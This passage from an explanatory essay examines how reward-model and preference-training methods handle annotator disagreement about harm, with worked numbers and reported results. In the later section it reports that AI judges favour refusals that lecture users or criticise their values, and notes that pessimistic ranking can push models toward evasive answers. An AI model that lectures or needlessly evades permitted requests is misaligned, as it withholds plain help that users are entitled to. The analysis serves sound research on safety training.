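Down-weighting can also shift training away from whole categories. Suppose two harm categories have 1,000 pairs each, all labelled by five equally reliable annotators. In the first, 80% of pairs are unanimous and 20% split three to two. In the second, the proportions are reversed. With the weights above, the second category has 27% less total influence than the first. If the developer dropped every contested pair instead, the second category would have 75% less.

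Giving less influence to pairs that split annotators is partly justified if the splits are random error, because those labels are less informative. If annotators split because only some of them recognise a harm, the method reduces influence where protection was already weakest. A developer could rescale the weights so that each category keeps the same total while its more reliable labels still count for more. The published tests don't include this rescaling, and it would not restore the minority's view on any particular pair.

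### Predicting a range of reactions

A distributional reward model treats disagreement as real and predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. The version by Zhang and colleagues predicts the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. It subtracts one answer's distribution from the other's to predict how people will vote. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of at least 0.5 as a preference, and one of at least 1.5 as a strong preference.

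Suppose the pet refusal has a mean of 1 and the list of methods a mean of 0. If the two scores vary independently, the predicted votes depend heavily on the spread:

| Standard deviation of each score | Prefer the refusal | Tie | Prefer the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 36% |

An ordinary reward model would represent both rows by a single gap. The distributional model can record that reactions in the second row are far more divided, even though the average is the same in both rows.

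In tests on MultiPref, this raised the AUROC for detecting contested pairs from 0.458 to 0.615, while accuracy at predicting choices barely changed (66.3% and 66.4%). On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts how many people would give each score from 1 to 5 reached an AUROC of 0.648. These results are useful but modest, since guessing would score 0.5. Zhang and colleagues did not use the models to tune a chatbot.

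The researchers used a model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests that an AI judge scores. Of the 50 prompts the model ranked as most divisive, 21 involved disagreement over whether to comply or refuse. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability, because the judge penalises refusals that follow a reasonable policy. Applying the same filter to training data would remove many of the examples that teach a model when to refuse.

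Siththaranjan and colleagues used the predicted spread to rank answers by a pessimistic score rather than by the mean. An answer has only a 1% chance of falling below this score, which for a normal distribution is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. For example, a harmful answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 scores −1.33. A refusal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 0.03, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

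| Reward model trained on mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed scores, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution over fixed scores, pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Normal distribution, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, pessimistic score | 20.3% | 66.4% |

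This is one of the few direct safety results for these methods. The gain comes entirely from the pessimistic ranking, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when ranking by average score. The test covered jailbreaks as a whole, so it is unclear which kinds of harm the pessimistic ranking helped prevent.

Pessimistic ranking protects a minority of annotators who see a harm, and nobody has to identify them first. It would equally penalise an answer that a few people dislike for bad reasons. If some annotators object to any friendly answer about gay relationships, the scores for those answers will vary widely, and a pessimistic ranking will favour more evasive ones.

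### Training on the vote share

Soft labels are a more modest way to keep disagreement. The developer records how strongly the annotators as a group favoured one answer, instead of just which answer won, and uses that number as the vote share in the crowd-averaged loss described earlier. This resembles label smoothing, except that the amount of smoothing varies by pair.

*FGD-Align*, by Pan, Yu and colleagues, applies this to DPO. It converts a clear preference to 0.9, a slight one to 0.7 and a tie to 0.5, then combines these values across annotators and criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Even a unanimous, clear preference therefore has a best-fitting gap of only 2.20.

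On 200 MultiPref pairs with high agreement, a Qwen model trained this way picked the preferred answer 90.0% of the time, compared with 79.5% for standard DPO on majority labels. On 200 contested pairs, its predictions were on average 7.9 percentage points from an even split, compared with 10.0 for standard DPO. The untuned model was already 8.0 points away, so the method avoided adding false confidence but taught the model little about which pairs divide people. The method scored 0.812 for telling contested pairs from agreed ones, compared with 0.751 for standard DPO. These scores are far above those of Zhang and colleagues on the same dataset, probably because the two teams selected and tested pairs differently.

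The method could reduce safety coverage because it weights each criterion by its kappa when combining votes. If the only two criteria were helpfulness, with a kappa of 0.6, and harmlessness, with a kappa of 0.2, helpfulness would get 75% of the weight. Kappa can be low because few pairs differ in harm, so a rare harm could lose influence even when annotators recognise it well. Within each criterion, the method also gives less weight to annotators far from the consensus. Pan and colleagues present the method as preserving minority views, and the tuned model did give more varied answers to disputed prompts than standard DPO. But varied answers are not necessarily safe, and the tests did not measure safety by category or group.

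Most datasets have no vote shares to train on. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) estimated them by asking the language model Llama-3-70B to judge each pair ten times. The reward model then had to separate the two answers' scores by an extra margin, which was 1 when all ten judgements matched and 0 when they split evenly.

Three people then estimated, for 150 test pairs, how many of ten people would prefer each answer. The correlation between the reward model's outputs and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on prompts with several good answers and stayed at about 0.80 on prompts with one right answer. The ten judgements come from one model, so their variation reflects that model's uncertainty. If the model rates a patronising answer as kind with high confidence, all ten judgements will match and training will widen the gap in the wrong direction.

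### Protecting the worst-off group

Soft labels still give a minority no more influence than its share of the votes. Two methods from 2024, MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization, focus training on whichever group the model serves worst. One way is to calculate the loss separately for each group and minimise the largest loss.

In the earlier 80/20 example, most annotators mildly prefer answer A, which badly harms the rest. Pooling gives a gap of 0.34 in favour of A. Minimising the largest group loss gives a gap of zero regardless of group sizes, because any move towards A raises the minority's loss above the majority's, and any move towards B raises the majority's above the minority's. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the tuned model would write A 97% of the time under pooling and half the time under the group-loss method.

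A group of careless annotators has the same power. Suppose most annotators favour the safer answer in 90% of their votes, but one group answers by tossing coins. That group's loss is lowest when the gap is zero and exceeds the other annotators' loss whenever the gap is positive. Minimising the larger loss therefore sets the gap to zero, which erases the safety preference.

A fairer comparison uses excess loss, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss that any gap could give it. The next table assumes that the coin-tossers are 10% of the annotators:

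| Situation | Pooled gap | Smallest worst loss | Smallest worst excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% mildly prefer A, and 20% firmly prefer B | 0.34 for A | 0 | 0.80 for B |
| 90% mostly prefer the safer answer, and 10% toss coins | 1.82 for safer | 0 | 0.92 for safer |

Excess loss protects the minority in the first case and keeps a clear preference for safety in the second because it gives more influence to the group that chooses most consistently, whatever its reason. A group that always picked the shorter answer would get the same protection as one that always rejected the dangerous answer.

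These objectives also require knowing which annotators to group together. Demographic traits explain little of the variation between annotators, so a method that protects the worst-off demographic group may miss people who share a concern but not a background. Protecting rater groups helps target groups only if the people at risk are among the raters. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on serving diverse users relied on simulated disagreements, which make the groups much more clearly separated than they would be in practice.

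### More annotators, and different ones

Changes to the labels can supply information that no loss function can recover. The most obvious change is to collect more labels where people disagree. A developer could start with three labels per pair and collect six more only when the first three disagree. If 90% of people prefer the safer answer, the first three will split 27% of the time. If 60% prefer it, they will split 72% of the time. For 10,000 pairs divided equally between these two levels of agreement, the plan needs about 59,700 labels, compared with 90,000 for nine on every pair.

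Collecting no more labels once three annotators agree is less reliable for contested harms. If 60% of annotators prefer the safer answer, three matching votes will be for the less safe one 23% of the time. If 90% prefer the safer answer, this happens about once in 700 unanimous votes. It is therefore safer to use a well-labelled sample to set the number of labels for each harm category than to decide pair by pair.

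If annotators don't see a harm, collecting more votes from them won't reveal it, but recruiting people from other groups can. Even then, if a group makes up 10% of annotators, a random panel of five will include none of its members 59% of the time. Reserving a place for the group on each panel solves that problem, but its member can still be outvoted four to one. Recruitment changes the trained model only if the developer also keeps track of who voted, gives some votes more weight, or has a rule for acting on a minority's objection.

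Ali and colleagues found that training on women's ratings produced a different model from training on men's, but they did not test whether either model better protected women as a target group.

### Asking separate questions

Separate questions about helpfulness and harmlessness remove one source of disagreement, which is that annotators trade the two off differently. Ji and colleagues compared both designs on three versions of their Alpaca model. The table shows how often each tuned model beat its untuned version:

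| Model | Helpfulness, one label | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, one label | Harmlessness, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better in all six comparisons. However, the gain in harmlessness ranged from 0.4 to 5.7 points, and the different training algorithm may account for some of it.

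Part of the gain may also come from a second kind of label. Annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and the team used those marks to train a "cost model" that gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. This score can show that both answers in a pair are unacceptable, which a choice between them cannot. In a check against people's safety grades, a score of zero roughly separated the answers they considered safe from those they considered unsafe.

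Training then maximises the model's helpfulness while keeping its cost under a limit. If the limit applies to the average cost over all prompts, the model can meet it while still doing badly on one type of harm. For example, if nine categories have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which looks safe. A separate limit for each category would prevent this, and PKU-SafeRLHF's 19 harm labels would make such limits possible. The win rates above are also averages over all categories.

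Clearer guidelines can separate other questions that a single vote mixes together. DIVE's annotators, for example, score harm to themselves and harm to others separately, so a developer can distinguish an annotator who sees no harm from one who sees it but isn't personally affected. A single general question about harm would make these two kinds of judgement look like disagreement.

Padmakumar and colleagues asked annotators to predict how many of ten people would choose each answer, and found this more reliable than asking annotators for their own choices. This is a cheap way to estimate vote shares on matters of taste, but it can obscure harm. An annotator who finds an answer demeaning may correctly predict that most people won't, so the average of such predictions will reflect the majority's view more accurately than the harm.

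Guidelines that tell annotators to skip subjective cases, as PKU-SafeRLHF's did, can also raise agreement without improving protection. Questions about specific behaviour, like those in the clinicians' rubric for suicide risk, are more promising.

### Written rules and AI feedback

A company can also decide the contested question itself and write the answer down. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model replaces people in judging which answers are less harmful, using written principles, while people still compare answers for helpfulness. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, have a model check whether a refusal follows written rules and add the result to the score from an ordinary reward model. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in December 2024, a model learns the text of the safety policies and reasons about them before it answers.

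In all three designs, written policy replaces much of the safety guidance that used to come from human-labelled pairs, though people still choose the principles, write the examples and check the results. The three designs do not show how much human-labelled pairs still contribute to the safety of models released in 2026, which may combine several methods.

More specific rules remove more disagreement. Under a rule against explaining how to hit a pet, every competent judge will choose the refusal in the pet example, and the flip rate will be close to zero. Whoever wrote the rule has overruled the 40% of annotators who saw nothing wrong with the list, without changing their minds. A rule against patronising disabled people removes much less disagreement, because somebody still has to decide what is patronising. If a language model makes that decision, the result will reflect its own tendencies.

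Zhang and colleagues measured some of those tendencies on MultiPref pairs that had divided human annotators. When both answers were refusals and only one had a particular feature, the AI judge chose as follows:

| Feature of the refusal | Judge chose it | Judge rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages the user to seek professional help | 77% | 12% |
| Suggests a solution | 74% | 22% |
| Criticises the request or the user's values | 65% | 25% |
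| States plainly that it cannot comply | 22% | 71% |

A model trained on these verdicts would learn to lecture users more and to refuse less plainly, even though the annotators were divided. On the WildBench prompts where people disagreed over whether to comply or refuse, the benchmark's judge preferred the complying answer every time. These judges had only general instructions about quality, so their own preferences decided the disputed cases. A detailed safety rule might have changed the results.

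AI judges also make disagreement harder to see. Pan and colleagues had four leading models label preference pairs and found only 115 high-disagreement pairs for their test set, fewer than the 200 they used for each human dataset. Models that share training data and tendencies can agree on a verdict that many people would reject. In DisaBench, for example, the automated classifiers passed every pitying answer.

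One clear advantage of written rules over votes is that outsiders can read them. A disability organisation can object to a published rule about pity, but not to a preference pooled from thousands of anonymous choices. To use that advantage, a developer would have to compare the judge's decisions with those of people from each target group, for each type of harm, and publish where they differ.
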